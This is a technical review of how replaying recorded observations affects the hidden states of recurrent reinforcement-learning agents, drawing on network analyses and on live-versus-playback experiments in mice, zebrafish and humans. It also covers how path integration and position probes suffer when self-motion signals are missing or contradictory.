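The experiment is close to a replay, and it shows that fifty or more correct observations may not be enough to bring a network back to its original state. The test is severe, because the pixels have values between 0 and 1 and noise of that size hides most of the picture. Wang and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and report individual examples, with no estimate of how often poisoning occurs. They examined Q values and actions, so it is unknown whether a probe for something like the pole's angle would also have failed.

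Another of their measurements may explain why the effect lasts. They calculated how strongly the Q values at the end of an episode depended on each earlier observation. In the fully visible games, the Q values depended on observations from the whole episode, even though the latest observation is sufficient and the networks had a connection that bypassed the memory. One plausible explanation is that useless memories do not hurt the agent's performance as long as the histories resemble those in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents with a fixed window of inputs may be harder to poison, but they did not test this.

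A foreign trajectory usually disturbs the agent's internal state less than a frame full of noise. Each observation may be familiar even though the sequence is not, and nobody seems to have measured how much poisoning that causes. The corridor agent shows how an unfamiliar sequence can, in principle, weaken an encoding. Suppose its network adds 0.1 to an internal sum at every hallway reading and outputs the hyperbolic tangent of that sum, which never exceeds 1. A common recurrent design, the LSTM, can count in this way. The output rises by 0.045 between the 9th and 10th readings. If a recording of a hesitant walker contains 40 hallway readings, the output rises by only 0.00015 between the last two. The network is still counting, but this step is about 300 times smaller, and a probe trained on short walks could hardly tell 39 readings from 40. Agents that take their previous action as an input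 face a further conflict when the recorded actions are somebody else's.

### More than one stable response to the same recording

A network that starts in the wrong internal state may eventually recover, but some networks never do, because the same inputs can sustain two or more patterns of activity. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) defines the echo index as the number of stable responses a network has to one input sequence. An index of 1 means that the starting state eventually stops affecting the network's activity. A higher index can be a sign of faulty training, but some tasks require it.

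The corridor task is one of them if the corridor can be arbitrarily long. To distinguish north from south all the way to the junction, the network needs two stable responses to identical hallway readings.

A memory of one number is enough to show how this works:

h(t) = tanh( 2h(t−1) + u(t) )

Let u be zero for every hallway reading. Then h approaches 0.96 from any positive starting value and −0.96 from any negative one, so it can store "north" as a positive number and "south" as a negative one. If we replay the hallway without the cue, starting from h = 0.01, h reaches 0.92 after eight steps. It appears to be a clear record of a northern goal, although the network has received no information about the goal.

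In each replayed episode, a probe would decode a definite goal. But if small chance differences in the starting state determine which goal it is, the probe is right half the time, and its average score is the same as if the network had no goal encoding.

Both the network and the recording determine whether a wrong start is permanent. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) reports that a network under weak inputs keeps as many stable responses as it has stable states without input, while strong inputs leave only one. For inputs in between, the number can depend on how many times in a row each input occurs. The one-number memory behaves the same way. If it is at −0.96, repeated inputs of 0.5 never move it to the positive side. Moving it there takes twelve inputs of 0.6 in a row, or a single input of 2.

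A recording with strong, distinctive observations may erase the effect of a wrong initial internal state, while a long stretch of uninformative observations can preserve it. Two recordings of the same corridor can also have different effects if one walker spends longer in some places than the other.

### Patterns that the agent and its environment produce together

Some patterns of activity last in a live run only because the agent's actions keep producing the observations that sustain them. Li and colleagues studied this in agents that attempt the same task many times, returning to the start each time they reach the goal but keeping their memory. In one task, the agent crosses a maze of 10 by 10 cells and sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it. Other tasks are video games.

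After a few attempts the agent settles on a route, and its hidden state then follows a closed path. Each round ends within roughly 0.00001 of where it began, although nothing resets the hidden state. Li and colleagues found such paths in three network designs and with two training methods. They describe them as limit cycles, which are repeating paths to which nearby states return. They define these cycles over the joint state (s, h) of the agent and its environment, where s is the state of the environment and h is the hidden state.

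To test whether the paths are stable, researchers nudged the system and measured whether the nudged and original runs converged or diverged. The runs converged in trained agents and diverged in untrained networks. Recovery took longer in two games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where enemies or fish move on their own and the observations repeat less regularly.

Part of this stability doesn't depend on the loop. Li and colleagues prove that if every step of the network brings hidden states within some region closer together, a repeating sequence of observations drives all of them onto one repeating path. The proof treats the observations as given, so it also applies to a recording. But it only covers states within one such region, and a network can have several.

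Li and colleagues tested an opened loop in the experiment that produced the "ghost orbits", where each copy of the network received 1,000 steps of recorded observations. In a live run, a ghost orbit soon breaks up because the network's actions are wrong. For example, if the network turns left where the recorded agent went straight on, the next observation is different and the hidden state leaves the orbit. In the replay, the next recorded observation arrives regardless of what the network does, so the orbit can continue indefinitely.

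It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary replays. Li and colleagues opened the loop to collect cycles and discard the inconsistent ones, and didn't compare live activations with replayed ones. Their starting states were also far from typical, because they drew each number from a standard normal distribution. That puts about a third of the values outside the range from −1 to 1 in which a GRU's hidden values normally stay. A replay that starts from zeros, or from a state saved a few steps too early, may end up on a ghost orbit much less often.

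Li and colleagues also measured how much the hidden state helps an agent that is back at the start of a maze. An agent new to a maze typically searches for about 250 steps before it settles on a route. They took the hidden state of an agent that had already settled, kept only the dimensions most closely related to its route, and randomised the others. An agent given this state at the start typically settled after about 50 steps. Randomising only the route-related dimensions removed the advantage. A researcher who replays a late episode starting from an empty memory therefore supplies the right observations but leaves out whatever the agent learned in earlier episodes.

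Other patterns can't be detected by studying the controller alone. The controller of Aguilera and colleagues' robot has a single state variable, so near a resting point it can only move toward or away from that point at a fixed rate. Describing the robot in its environment takes three variables (the controller's phase, the strength of the stimulus and the direction of the peak), which together can spiral into the resting point. When Aguilera and colleagues increased the sensor's sensitivity, the robot switched from corkscrew turns to a steadier approach at a setting of about 2.4, even though no property of the isolated controller changes there. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* reports something similar for training, where the stages of learning appear only in an analysis of the agent and environment as one system.

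Aguilera and colleagues argue that a passive copy loses the robot's "dynamical signature" even when it receives exactly the same input. They simulated 10,000 seconds of behaviour, put the robot into a new random state every 20 milliseconds, and plotted how fast the controller's phase changed at each value of the phase. The passive copy's plot looked like a blurred version of the isolated controller's, while the live robot's plot had a different shape.

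This is weaker evidence than it appears. For a given phase and input, the controller's equation allows only one rate of change, so the two plots can differ only if the copy was in a different state from the robot. The resets make that likely. Near its resting point, the controller loses 1% of a mismatch in about a millisecond, so about 84% of the mismatch remains at the next reset. The noise-free result, in which the copy converged to the original, suggests that the copy would have shown the same signature if it had started each interval in the same state as the original.

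### What can happen in a deterministic network

Most recurrent agents update their memory deterministically once their weights are frozen, even if they choose actions at random. In these agents, the kind of noise Buckley and Toyoizumi describe can't make a replay diverge from the live run, apart from rounding errors. Agents that sample part of their memory, such as the Dreamer agents, can end up in a different state if the replay uses fresh random draws.

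Losing feedback still affects a deterministic network if the replay starts from the wrong state. In Buckley and Toyoizumi's example, a live agent with corrective feedback removes 99% of a disturbance in 3.2 units of time. In a replay, the same mismatch takes 4.8 units to shrink that far, because only the leak reduces it. If τ is ten times as long, it takes 7.7 units in the live agent and 48 in the replay.

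Poisoning, multiple stable responses and ghost orbits can all occur in a deterministic network. Repeating the replay won't reveal them, because the network produces the same wrong activations each time.

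## What have direct comparisons of live control and replay measured?

The most direct test presents the same stimulus twice, once while the subject's own actions produce it and once as a playback, and compares the activity. Neuroscientists have run this test on mice, zebrafish and people, but nobody appears to have published one on an artificial agent. The test would reveal little about a deterministic network with a complete recording, because the induction argument already predicts identical activations. It is less clear how much an encoding weakens when the recording is incomplete or comes from another agent. At least one study has compared live runs with routes copied from another agent.

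### Recurrent agents on a copied route

The agents in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* learn to find an unmarked target in the top-right corner of a square maze. In some episodes, a pink wall closes a shortcut that is otherwise open. The agents see the colour and distance of the walls along twelve lines of sight. Their memory is a GRU with a hidden state of 64 numbers, and it does not receive the agent's actions as input.

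The researchers wanted to know whether the hidden state contains information about the route an agent is about to take. They collected hidden states from the lower part of the maze and sorted them into two sets, depending on whether the agent went on to take the shortcut or the long way round. They then paired states across the two sets so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible, and calculated

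W = (total distance between partners) / (N × D)

where N is the number of pairs and D is the greatest distance between any two recorded states. A higher W means that the sets are further apart.

W rose during training, but a change in behaviour could explain the increase. A skilled agent takes the shortcut whenever it is open, so it sees the pink wall only when it takes the long route. The two sets would then separate even if the network encoded only the wall.

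The researchers used two controls to rule this out. In one, they kept only live episodes in which the shortcut was open. In the other, they made every agent repeat the actions of an agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time. The maze responds deterministically, so all the agents received the same observations. W still rose with training under both controls, so changes in behaviour can't be the whole explanation.

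Copying a route also changes what W measures, because the other agent's actions determine which set a hidden state belongs to, rather than the agent's own policy as in a live run. A network could separate the sets by encoding its recent path and heading, without planning.

The paper's discussion adds that controlling the stimuli "can diminish the strength of representations" and might hide some encodings completely. It gives no figure for the loss, and a fall in W would be hard to interpret. For example, if a copied route pushes the network into a single extreme state that doubles D, W halves even though the two sets are as far apart as before. A missing action input can't explain the loss, because these agents never had one. The cause might be an unfamiliar history, or a conflict between the copied route and the route the agent would have chosen.

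Agents trained with different chances of an open shortcut had different values of W in live runs. These differences shrank or disappeared under both controls. One of the controls used only live episodes, so choosing comparable live episodes may sometimes be enough, without a copied route.

Live runs also have drawbacks. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) argues that recording directly from an agent's trajectories adds bias from exploratory or suboptimal paths, which makes the agent's intended strategy harder to isolate. Its method instead samples stable activations under controlled conditions. This is reasonable for studying a settled strategy, but only a live run can show what the network encodes while the agent acts.

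### Mice in a corridor that repeats itself

*Spatial modulation of visual responses arises in cortex with active navigation* (Diamanti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed comparison in animals. Mice with their heads held still ran on a wheel to move through a 100 cm virtual corridor. The walls had a grating at 20 cm, a plaid at 40 cm, and the same two patterns again at 60 and 80 cm, so any point in the first half of this sequence looks like the point 40 cm further on. A neuron that responds only to the picture should respond equally at both points, much as the T-maze agent gets the same reading in every hallway cell.

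Diamanti and colleagues measured the difference with a spatial modulation index:

SMI = (Rp − Rn) / (Rp + Rn)

Rp is the neuron's response at its preferred position and Rn is its response at the matching position 40 cm away. The index is 0 if the two responses are equal and 1 if the neuron responds at only one position. To avoid picking out chance peaks, the researchers found each neuron's preferred position from the odd-numbered trials and calculated the index from the even-numbered ones.

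After the live session, they replayed the same video regardless of what the mouse did. They analysed periods when the mouse was running separately from those when it was at rest. The table gives the median index for the primary visual cortex (V1), six higher visual areas around it, and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. The last column gives the ratio Rp/Rn calculated from each index.

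| Area | Mouse during replay | Sessions | Index, live | Index, replay | Rp/Rn, live → replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGN | Running | 18 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.2 → 1.1 |
| LGN | At rest | 18 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.2 → 1.1 |
| V1 | Running | 32 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 2.4 → 2.2 |
| V1 | At rest | 24 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 2.2 → 1.4 |
| Higher areas | Running | 41 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Higher areas | At rest | 33 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 2.0 → 1.2 |

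The live values differ between the running and resting rows because each row includes only sessions with at least ten suitable replay trials. All four decreases in the cortex were statistically significant, but the two in the LGN were not.

The running condition controls for the general effect of running on the brain. A mouse's visual cortex is much less active when the mouse stands still, which alone could weaken a position signal. During running replay, the mouse's running no longer matched the movement of the scene. Average activity in V1 and the higher areas was about the same as in the live session, but the index fell by about 10% in V1 and by a third in the higher areas. When the mouse rested during replay, the index fell by about half in V1 and by two thirds in the higher areas. Much of that extra loss may come from standing still.

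Diamanti and colleagues counted speeds above 1 cm/s as running and speeds below 5 cm/s as rest, so slow walking could count as both. The replay also always came after the live session, so tiredness or adaptation could have contributed to differences between the two.

It is also unclear whether the cortex lost information about position or encoded it differently. The replay index used each neuron's preferred position from the live session. Suppose a neuron's responses at two positions are 3 and 1 in the live session and 1 and 3 in replay. Its index changes from 0.5 to −0.5, although it distinguishes the positions equally well in both. The lower median therefore shows that neurons responded differently than in the live session, but a decoder trained on the replay might still have found the mouse's position.

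LGN neurons responded mainly to the picture, so their index was close to zero in every condition and could not fall much. In a recurrent agent, the layers that process an observation before it reaches the memory should behave similarly, because their activations don't depend on history.

### Being carried instead of moving

Diamanti and colleagues cite earlier research in which most place cells lost their place fields when an animal viewed an environment passively. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. This effect is larger than the one in V1, but during passive viewing the animal neither issues commands to move nor senses motion through its inner ear. An animal carried through a room lacks only the commands, so its place cells may not respond as they do in passive viewing. Diamanti and colleagues held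 their mice's heads still even in the live sessions, so those mice never had inner-ear signals that matched their movement through the corridor.

*Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) describes the best-known experiment on passive transport, Held and Hein's 1963 study of development in kittens. The kittens were raised in the dark except for an hour a day on a carousel. One kitten moved freely while a second sat in a basket that copied its movements, so both had the same visual experience. After eight weeks, the active kitten's vision was indistinguishable from that of kittens raised normally, while the passive kitten had serious problems.

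*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar comparison in artificial agents, pairing an active agent with a passive one that learns from the active agent's data. In one version, the passive agent started as a copy of a trained network and then continued learning. It kept its initial performance better when more of the lower layers were frozen.

Both experiments suggest that control affects what a brain or network learns. A trained agent's weights are already fixed during replay, so neither experiment shows how strong an encoding will be when the agent receives a recording.

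### Zebrafish neurons that change and neurons that don't

Mice move their bodies during a replay, which adds sensations that were not in the original session. Ahrens, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Two-photon calcium imaging during fictive navigation in virtual environments*, avoided such sensations by paralysing zebrafish larvae. They recorded the nerve signals that would have moved the tail, which a computer used to move a scene displayed under the fish. Vision was the only feedback during both live control and replay. In one experiment, the fish steered for five minutes through an environment with bright and dark areas, and then saw a replay of the scene.

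Ahrens and colleagues describe the activity of one forebrain neuron as identical under live control and replay. Two others in the same fish also followed the scene in both conditions, but their responses varied in strength, perhaps because the fish's behavioural state had changed. A fourth neuron, from another fish in a simpler task, tracked attempted swimming, and its activity differed greatly in the replay. The fish also swam fairly continuously under live control but alternated between quiet periods and vigorous bursts during the replay.

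These individual examples show that replay can leave one encoding intact while altering another in the same animal, but they don't establish what proportion of neurons change. A neuron tied to swimming may still be working normally during replay, with its activity differing only because the fish swims at different times.

Buckley and Toyoizumi re-analysed recordings from the simpler task to look for an overall pattern. In that task, stripes drift under the fish to imitate a current, and the fish's attempts to swim slow them down. Slow fluctuations in neural activity, with cycles of roughly 7 to 100 seconds, were smaller under live control than in replay, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.046). Pairs of neurons were also less correlated under live control, and the evidence for this is stronger (p = 0.005).

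Extra swimming probably doesn't explain this result. The fish attempted to swim more under live control, but Buckley and Toyoizumi found that trials with more swimming tended to have slightly larger slow fluctuations, so the extra swimming should have produced the opposite result.

They also tested whether feedback could account for the differences between neurons. From the replay data, they estimated how the moving pattern affected each neuron and how each neuron's activity related to swimming, then combined the two to estimate how strong the neuron's feedback would be in a live loop. Neurons with stronger corrective feedback generally fluctuated less under live control relative to replay. The rank correlation was 0.39, which supports the feedback model but accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank.

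Sensory feedback is probably not the only cause. In rodents, slow fluctuations also shrink when the animal starts moving its whiskers, even after researchers have cut the nerve that carries sensation from them. Buckley and Toyoizumi found that the reduction takes longer to appear after the cut, which suggests that sensory feedback contributes alongside signals from inside the brain.

The zebrafish data also show a problem with live recordings. Under live control, the moving pattern affects a neuron and the neuron can affect the pattern, so a correlation between them doesn't show which caused the other. Buckley and Toyoizumi measured a different relationship live than in replay, particularly for neurons with strong feedback. By accounting for this feedback loop, they predicted the live relationship with about 20% less squared error than by assuming it matched the one in replay. A probe that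 works only in live runs may likewise be decoding activity that causes the variable. Such activity still encodes the variable, but the network may not be estimating the variable from its observations.

### Responses to a scene that suddenly stops

Some signals depend on the match between movement and vision. In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026) recorded EEG from people as they walked through a virtual corridor in a headset. Every 10 to 15 seconds, the scene stopped for half a second while the person kept walking. These stops produced a strong response over the visual cortex that peaked after about 180 milliseconds. The response was much smaller when seated participants watched a playback with the same stops.

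Walking did not appear to strengthen every visual response. After each stop, the view jumped to the participant's current position, and the response to this jump was similar in both conditions. Solyga and colleagues also tested the effect of order with a separate group, who watched the previous participant's playback before walking. The response to a stop was again larger during walking.

The comparison is limited because the playback left out head tilt, to reduce nausea, and some people took part in only one of the two conditions. But the few participants who watched a playback with head tilt also responded less than they did when walking. Nobody walked during the playback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of walking from that of having the scene match one's steps.

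Jordan and Keller (2023), in *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex*, made that separation in mice. The locus coeruleus is a small group of brainstem cells that supplies the cortex with noradrenaline. Its activity closely follows pupil size, a common measure of arousal. When the virtual scene stopped for one second, locus coeruleus axons responded more strongly during live control than during replay, even if the mouse was running both times. If the mouse was standing still during the replay, the axons' activity fell.

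Jordan and Keller attribute these results to the change in visuomotor error, the absolute difference between running speed and the speed of the scene. The speeds below are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Error before the stop | Error during the stop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, mouse runs at 20 cm/s | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Replay at 12 cm/s, mouse runs at 20 cm/s | 8 | 20 | +12 |
| Replay at 12 cm/s, mouse stands still | 12 | 0 | −12 |

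The order of the changes matches the order of the measured responses. This explanation only requires the brain to compare the animal's movement with the scene, not to register that it has lost control. In a replay, the movement and the scene no longer match even before the stop.

Even when animals ran during both live control and replay in Diamanti and colleagues' study, their arousal may have differed, because the mismatch itself affects the locus coeruleus. The effect of this difference may be small, since Jordan and Keller found that stimulating locus coeruleus axons had little immediate effect on responses in V1. But stimulation did accelerate learning, producing within minutes a change in visual responses that normally develops over days. An animal's brain may therefore change between a live session and the replay that follows it.

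### How far the animal results apply to networks

An exact replay gives a network both its recorded observations and its recorded actions. The animal experiments replay only the observations, so the mouse's sense of its own movement comes from what it is doing during the replay.

Replaying stimuli to a running animal is therefore most like giving a network recorded observations together with the actions it has just chosen. Replaying them to a resting animal is more like replacing those actions with zeros, or a "stay still" action, at every step. Paralysed zebrafish have no sensations from a moving body, but their brains still produce new swimming commands during the replay. None of these experiments reproduces the complete input to the brain, so a weaker response in an animal during replay doesn't conflict with the proof that exact replay preserves a network's activations.

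Animals also differ between conditions in ways that a deterministic network with frozen weights does not. Their arousal changes, their neurons generate new noise, and they continue to learn. In Diamanti and colleagues' study, the median index in V1 rose from 0.24 to 0.45 over the first five days in the corridor. An animal also begins the replay in the state the live session left it in, while a researcher can return a network to its saved hidden state. If a network's hidden state includes something like arousal, an exact replay would reproduce that too.

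For these reasons, the percentages from mice are poor estimates of how much a probe would lose in an artificial agent. For example, the halving of the index in V1 at rest partly reflects a much less active cortex. The difference between types of neuron is more likely to carry over to artificial agents. Signals that depended mainly on the current picture changed little in replay, while several that also depended on the animal's movement became weaker or followed its new movements. In a network with an action input, a researcher could test for this difference by comparing the same probe across replays that supply the recorded actions, newly chosen actions, or zeros in place of actions.

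## How does a position estimate depend on the agent's own movements?

An agent that can't observe its location can still estimate it by starting from a known point and adding up its movements. Sailors call this dead reckoning, and researchers who study animals or neural networks call it path integration. It requires a self-motion signal, which is any input with information about how the agent has just moved or turned. If a recording leaves this signal out, or supplies one that doesn't match the recorded path, the estimate can go badly wrong even though every picture is correct.

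### Adding up turns and steps

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes path integration as updating an internal code for position. A movement Δx should change the code for position x, g(x), to g(x + Δx).

For an agent on a flat floor, let θ be its heading, Δθ(t) its turn at step t, and d(t) the distance it moves. Then

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + Δθ(t)

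x(t) = x(t−1) + d(t) cos θ(t)

y(t) = y(t−1) + d(t) sin θ(t)

The heading appears in both position equations, so a heading error affects every later step, while an error in one distance affects only that step.

Suppose an agent moves 0.25 m or turns 10 degrees at a time, like the blind navigator of Wijmans and colleagues. If the estimate leaves out one forward step, it stays 0.25 m off however far the agent walks. If it leaves out one turn and the agent then walks D metres in a straight line, the true and estimated paths separate at an angle of 10 degrees, and their ends are 2D sin 5°, or about 0.174D, apart. After 10 m, the estimate is about 1.74 m off.

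If an agent's position estimate misses a turn, the resulting error depends on the agent's straight-line distance from where it turned, not on how far it has walked since. The position error falls to zero if the agent returns to that place, although its heading estimate is still wrong. A probe for position could therefore seem to recover when a recording loops back, then fail again as the path leads away.

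Small random errors in heading also accumulate faster than small random errors in distance. If each step adds a random error of 1 degree to the heading estimate, the typical sideways error on a straight walk is about 0.65 m after 10 m and 5.1 m after 40 m. Random errors of 1 cm in the length of each step add up to 6 cm and 13 cm over the same distances.

### Networks that learn to integrate

Two studies from 2018 showed that recurrent networks can learn path integration from examples. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units on simulated paths of 500 steps. The networks received the simulated animal's speed and direction and learned to output its position. Because they were given the direction, they only had to add up steps.

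In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) gave their network forward speed and rate of turning as inputs, so it had to track its heading as well as its position. They set the network's initial state from the true starting position and heading. After 15 seconds of simulated movement in a square arena 2.2 m wide, the position decoded from the network was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

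Neither network chose its movements, yet both produced good position estimates. Path integration therefore doesn't require control over the path, as long as the self-motion signal matches the path. A passively moved animal may lose part of that signal along with control, but a recording can give a network the whole signal.

Dorrell and Whittington describe a circuit that can update the heading, and a version of it exists in the fruit fly. Its neurons form a ring, and a bump of activity on the ring marks the current heading. Two other groups of neurons respond to combinations of heading and turning, one for left turns and one for right. When one group is more active, it pushes the bump in its direction. If a recording supplied no turn signal, the two groups would be equally active and the bump would stay where it was. A trained network may work differently. Cueva and Wei found that the connections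 in theirs didn't resemble those in standard models of this type.

Some units in both networks were active at several regularly spaced locations, like the grid cells in the brains of mammals. Researchers disagree about which training choices produce these patterns, and Dorrell and Whittington recount several rounds of rebuttals. The dispute is mostly about the form of the code, which affects what a probe can decode. A unit whose activity repeats every 50 cm responds identically at 10 cm and 60 cm, so a decoder has to combine units with different spacings to work out position. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are best explained as a code that needs nonlinear decoding. A linear probe might therefore miss position information in live runs as well as in replay.

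The choice of coordinates can also lower a probe's score. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode their foraging agents' position relative to the origin of the arena, but couldn't reliably decode an egocentric version, which uses the agent as the reference point.

### What recent work has added

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, tested whether slower network dynamics improve the estimate. Their update is

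r(t+1) = (1−α) r(t) + α φ( W r(t) + U v(t) )

where r is the network's activity, v is the velocity, W and U are learned weights, and φ is a nonlinear function. With α = 1 this is an ordinary recurrent network, while a smaller α keeps part of the old activity at each step. The networks that kept some of their old activity estimated position more accurately. They also had more stable activity when the researchers added noise to the speed input, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to smoothing. Smoothing can average out brief errors, but it can't restore a movement that is missing from the recording.

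*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) sets the network's initial state from a true observation of its surroundings, and says this keeps drift, the gradual build-up of error, from growing without limit. By the equations above, however, a correct start removes only the initial error, which a perfect integrator would otherwise keep indefinitely. Errors in later velocities still accumulate unless something corrects them.

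Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, studied agents that move along a track and have to stop in an unmarked reward zone. At every step, the agent chooses "stop" or "go", and "go" moves it at a randomly drawn speed, which it receives as an input. On half the trials, it also receives a cue in the reward zone. The agents could still find the zone without the cue when the speeds were unlike those in training, so they weren't simply counting time steps.

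To check whether the agents used their position estimate, Hawes and Nolan held the two main components of the network's activity at values that normally correspond to a particular place. The agent stopped everywhere on the track if that place was in the reward zone or just before it, and nowhere if the place was far from the zone. Banino and colleagues found something similar in a navigating agent that stores the position code of its goal. When they replaced this code with the code for a random location, the agent went directly to that location and circled it, though the goal wasn't there.

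Even when a probe decodes position well, other parts of the agent's computation may be disrupted. Hawes and Nolan also fixed the sixth-largest component of activity, which accounted for 4.1% of the variance. This barely affected how well they could decode location, but it reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%. A replay could in principle also leave the probe's score high while disrupting activity that the agent needs to find its goal.

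### Correct, missing and contradictory movement signals

A recording has to supply different signals depending on how the network was built.

| Network | Movement input | What the network has to add up | Other information about position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | Speed and direction | Steps | Changes in movement near walls |
| Banino and colleagues, first network | Forward speed and rate of turning | Turns and steps | True starting position and heading |
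| Banino and colleagues, navigating agent | Noisy velocities | Turns and steps | Occasional visual cues |
| Zhang and colleagues | Velocity along two fixed axes | Steps | True starting position |
| Hawes and Nolan | Speed along a track | Steps | A cue in the reward zone on half the trials |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Current position and heading, plus the previous action | Nothing | The position input itself |

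Recorded actions can't always replace a missing sensor reading. In Hawes and Nolan's task, a "go" action can move the agent different distances, so a list of actions doesn't determine its position.

To see how large the errors can be, suppose a recorded agent walks 6 m east, turns left through 90 degrees in nine steps, and walks 3 m north. It ends 6 m east and 3 m north of its starting point. The table shows where a perfect integrator would place the agent if a replay supplied different self-motion signals.

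| Self-motion signal in the replay | Estimated end point | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps and turns | 6 m east, 3 m north | 0 |
| One of the nine turns missing | 6.5 m east, 3.0 m north | 0.5 m |
| All turns missing | 9 m east | 4.2 m |
| Left turns replaced by right turns | 6 m east, 3 m south | 6.0 m |
| A 0.25 m forward step in place of every turn | 11.25 m east | 6.0 m |
| Zeros throughout | The starting point | 6.7 m |

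The row in which forward steps replace the turns shows what could happen if the replay code fed back the agent's new choices and the agent preferred to walk straight. The network would then receive an ordinary history of movement, but for a different path, so a probe that correctly decoded the network's estimate would be marked wrong.

These calculations assume an ideal integrator. Nobody appears to have applied the same position probe to a trained agent while supplying correct, missing and contradictory signals in turn. Hawes and Nolan provide some indirect evidence about what happens when the signal is zero. When their agent stops without receiving a reward, its network settles into a state that preserves the current location. A replay that set the speed to zero would probably also leave the estimate near its last value while the recorded agent moved on.

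Their networks also correct some errors within a single step, but this probably wouldn't help with a faulty recording. When Hawes and Nolan changed the agent's speed for one step, the network's location code differed from the values expected for the true location, then returned to them on the next step. To find which connections were responsible, they split the recurrent weights into a sum of simple patterns and ranked these by strength. The error remained when they kept only the two strongest patterns, and matching the full network's correction took more than 224.

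The speed input in this test was accurate, but the network had processed it imperfectly. If the recorded speed is wrong, the same mechanism has no independent source for the true speed, so it would presumably adjust the location code to match the wrong input.

### How landmarks limit the error

A landmark provides evidence of position that doesn't depend on the agent's earlier movements. If an agent walks straight with a heading estimate that stays 10 degrees off, passes a landmark every L metres, and removes a fraction k of its position error at each sighting, the error just before each sighting settles at 0.174L/k metres. With L = 2 m and k = 0.5, that is 0.7 m, whereas without landmarks the error would keep growing. If the agent can also get its heading from the landmark, it can correct the heading error that causes the position error.

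A wall that the agent can't see or touch can still serve as a landmark. In Cueva and Wei's simulation, the animal changes direction at the edge of the arena to stay inside, and this turn is the network's only evidence of the wall. The squared error in the position estimate grew roughly linearly while the animal stayed away from the edge and fell after it reached one. With this correction, the average error remained stable on paths at least 10,000 times as long as those in training.

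This correction relies on the way animals move in the training data. A foreign trajectory might contain abrupt turns in the middle of the room, and the network could treat them as evidence of a wall and shift its estimate the wrong way. Cueva and Wei didn't test this, but the recording would cause this error even if its speeds and directions were accurate.

The navigating agent of Banino and colleagues uses visual landmarks. The network that tracks its position receives noisy velocities and, on about 5% of steps, a visual estimate of place and heading. This network must learn to find the agent's starting position from vision and to correct the drift that the noise causes. Training reduced its average error after 15 seconds from 88 cm to 12 cm. Replaying this agent exactly would require saving the noisy velocities and recording which steps included the visual estimate. The agent's previous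 action goes to a second network, which chooses its movements, so omitting the action would affect a different part of the agent than omitting the velocity.

Landmarks can also hide poor path integration. When Hawes and Nolan simplified their networks' connections and tested them at unfamiliar speeds, the agents still did well on trials with a cue but did much worse on trials without one. A replay with clear landmarks might likewise give a good position score even if the movement signals were missing. But the agent ignored the cue when Hawes and Nolan fixed its location code at a place far from the reward zone, so a wrong position estimate may also change how an agent responds to a correctly shown landmark.

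An agent that always has landmarks in view may not need to integrate its movements. Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, trained agents in a small T-shaped maze. With a restricted view, only agents with recurrent memory learned to find a reward at a fixed place from different starting points. With the whole maze in view, agents without recurrent memory also learned the task, but both kinds failed when the researchers removed the cues after the decision point. For agents that rely on visible landmarks, a replay without those landmarks may weaken the position estimate more than a replay without movement signals.

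### A blind navigator that receives its position

In the experiments of Wijmans and colleagues, the agent is blind and senses only its own motion, but software outside the recurrent network adds up the sensor's readings. At each step, the network receives the agent's current position and heading relative to the start, with no noise, along with the position of the goal. The main results therefore concern memory and maps of the surroundings, not path integration by the network.

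The agent must reach a point up to 30 m away in an unfamiliar house within 2,000 steps. It succeeded in 95.1% of 1,008 test episodes across 18 houses. Its path efficiency was 62.9%. An episode's efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, or zero if the agent fails. A simple wall-following program that always knew the shorter way around an obstacle reached every goal, but its efficiency was only 46%.

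Because the agent's position is part of its observation, a probe could probably decode it from a single observation. A high score would show only that the network had passed on its input. By contrast, the agent can discover walls only by moving.

### Collisions and the previous action

The agent has no collision sensor, but Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell from its memory whether its last action had caused a collision. The probe was right 98% of the time on new data, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that used only 10 of the 3,072 numbers in the memory was still right 96% of the time. The values of those ten numbers formed four clusters, one each for collisions, successful forward steps, left turns, and right turns.

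The network can detect a collision by comparing what the agent tried to do with how far it moved. The formula in the paper's main text gives only the observation and the previous memory as inputs, but the appendix also lists the previous action. A complete replay therefore needs both the recorded positions and actions.

If the replay code supplies actions that differ from the recorded ones, it can create false evidence of a collision or hide a real one. Suppose the recorded agent turned left, so its position stayed the same. If the code supplies "forward" as the previous action, the network receives a forward command with no forward movement, as it would after hitting a wall. If the recorded agent did hit a wall but the code supplies "turn left", the lack of forward movement no longer indicates a collision.

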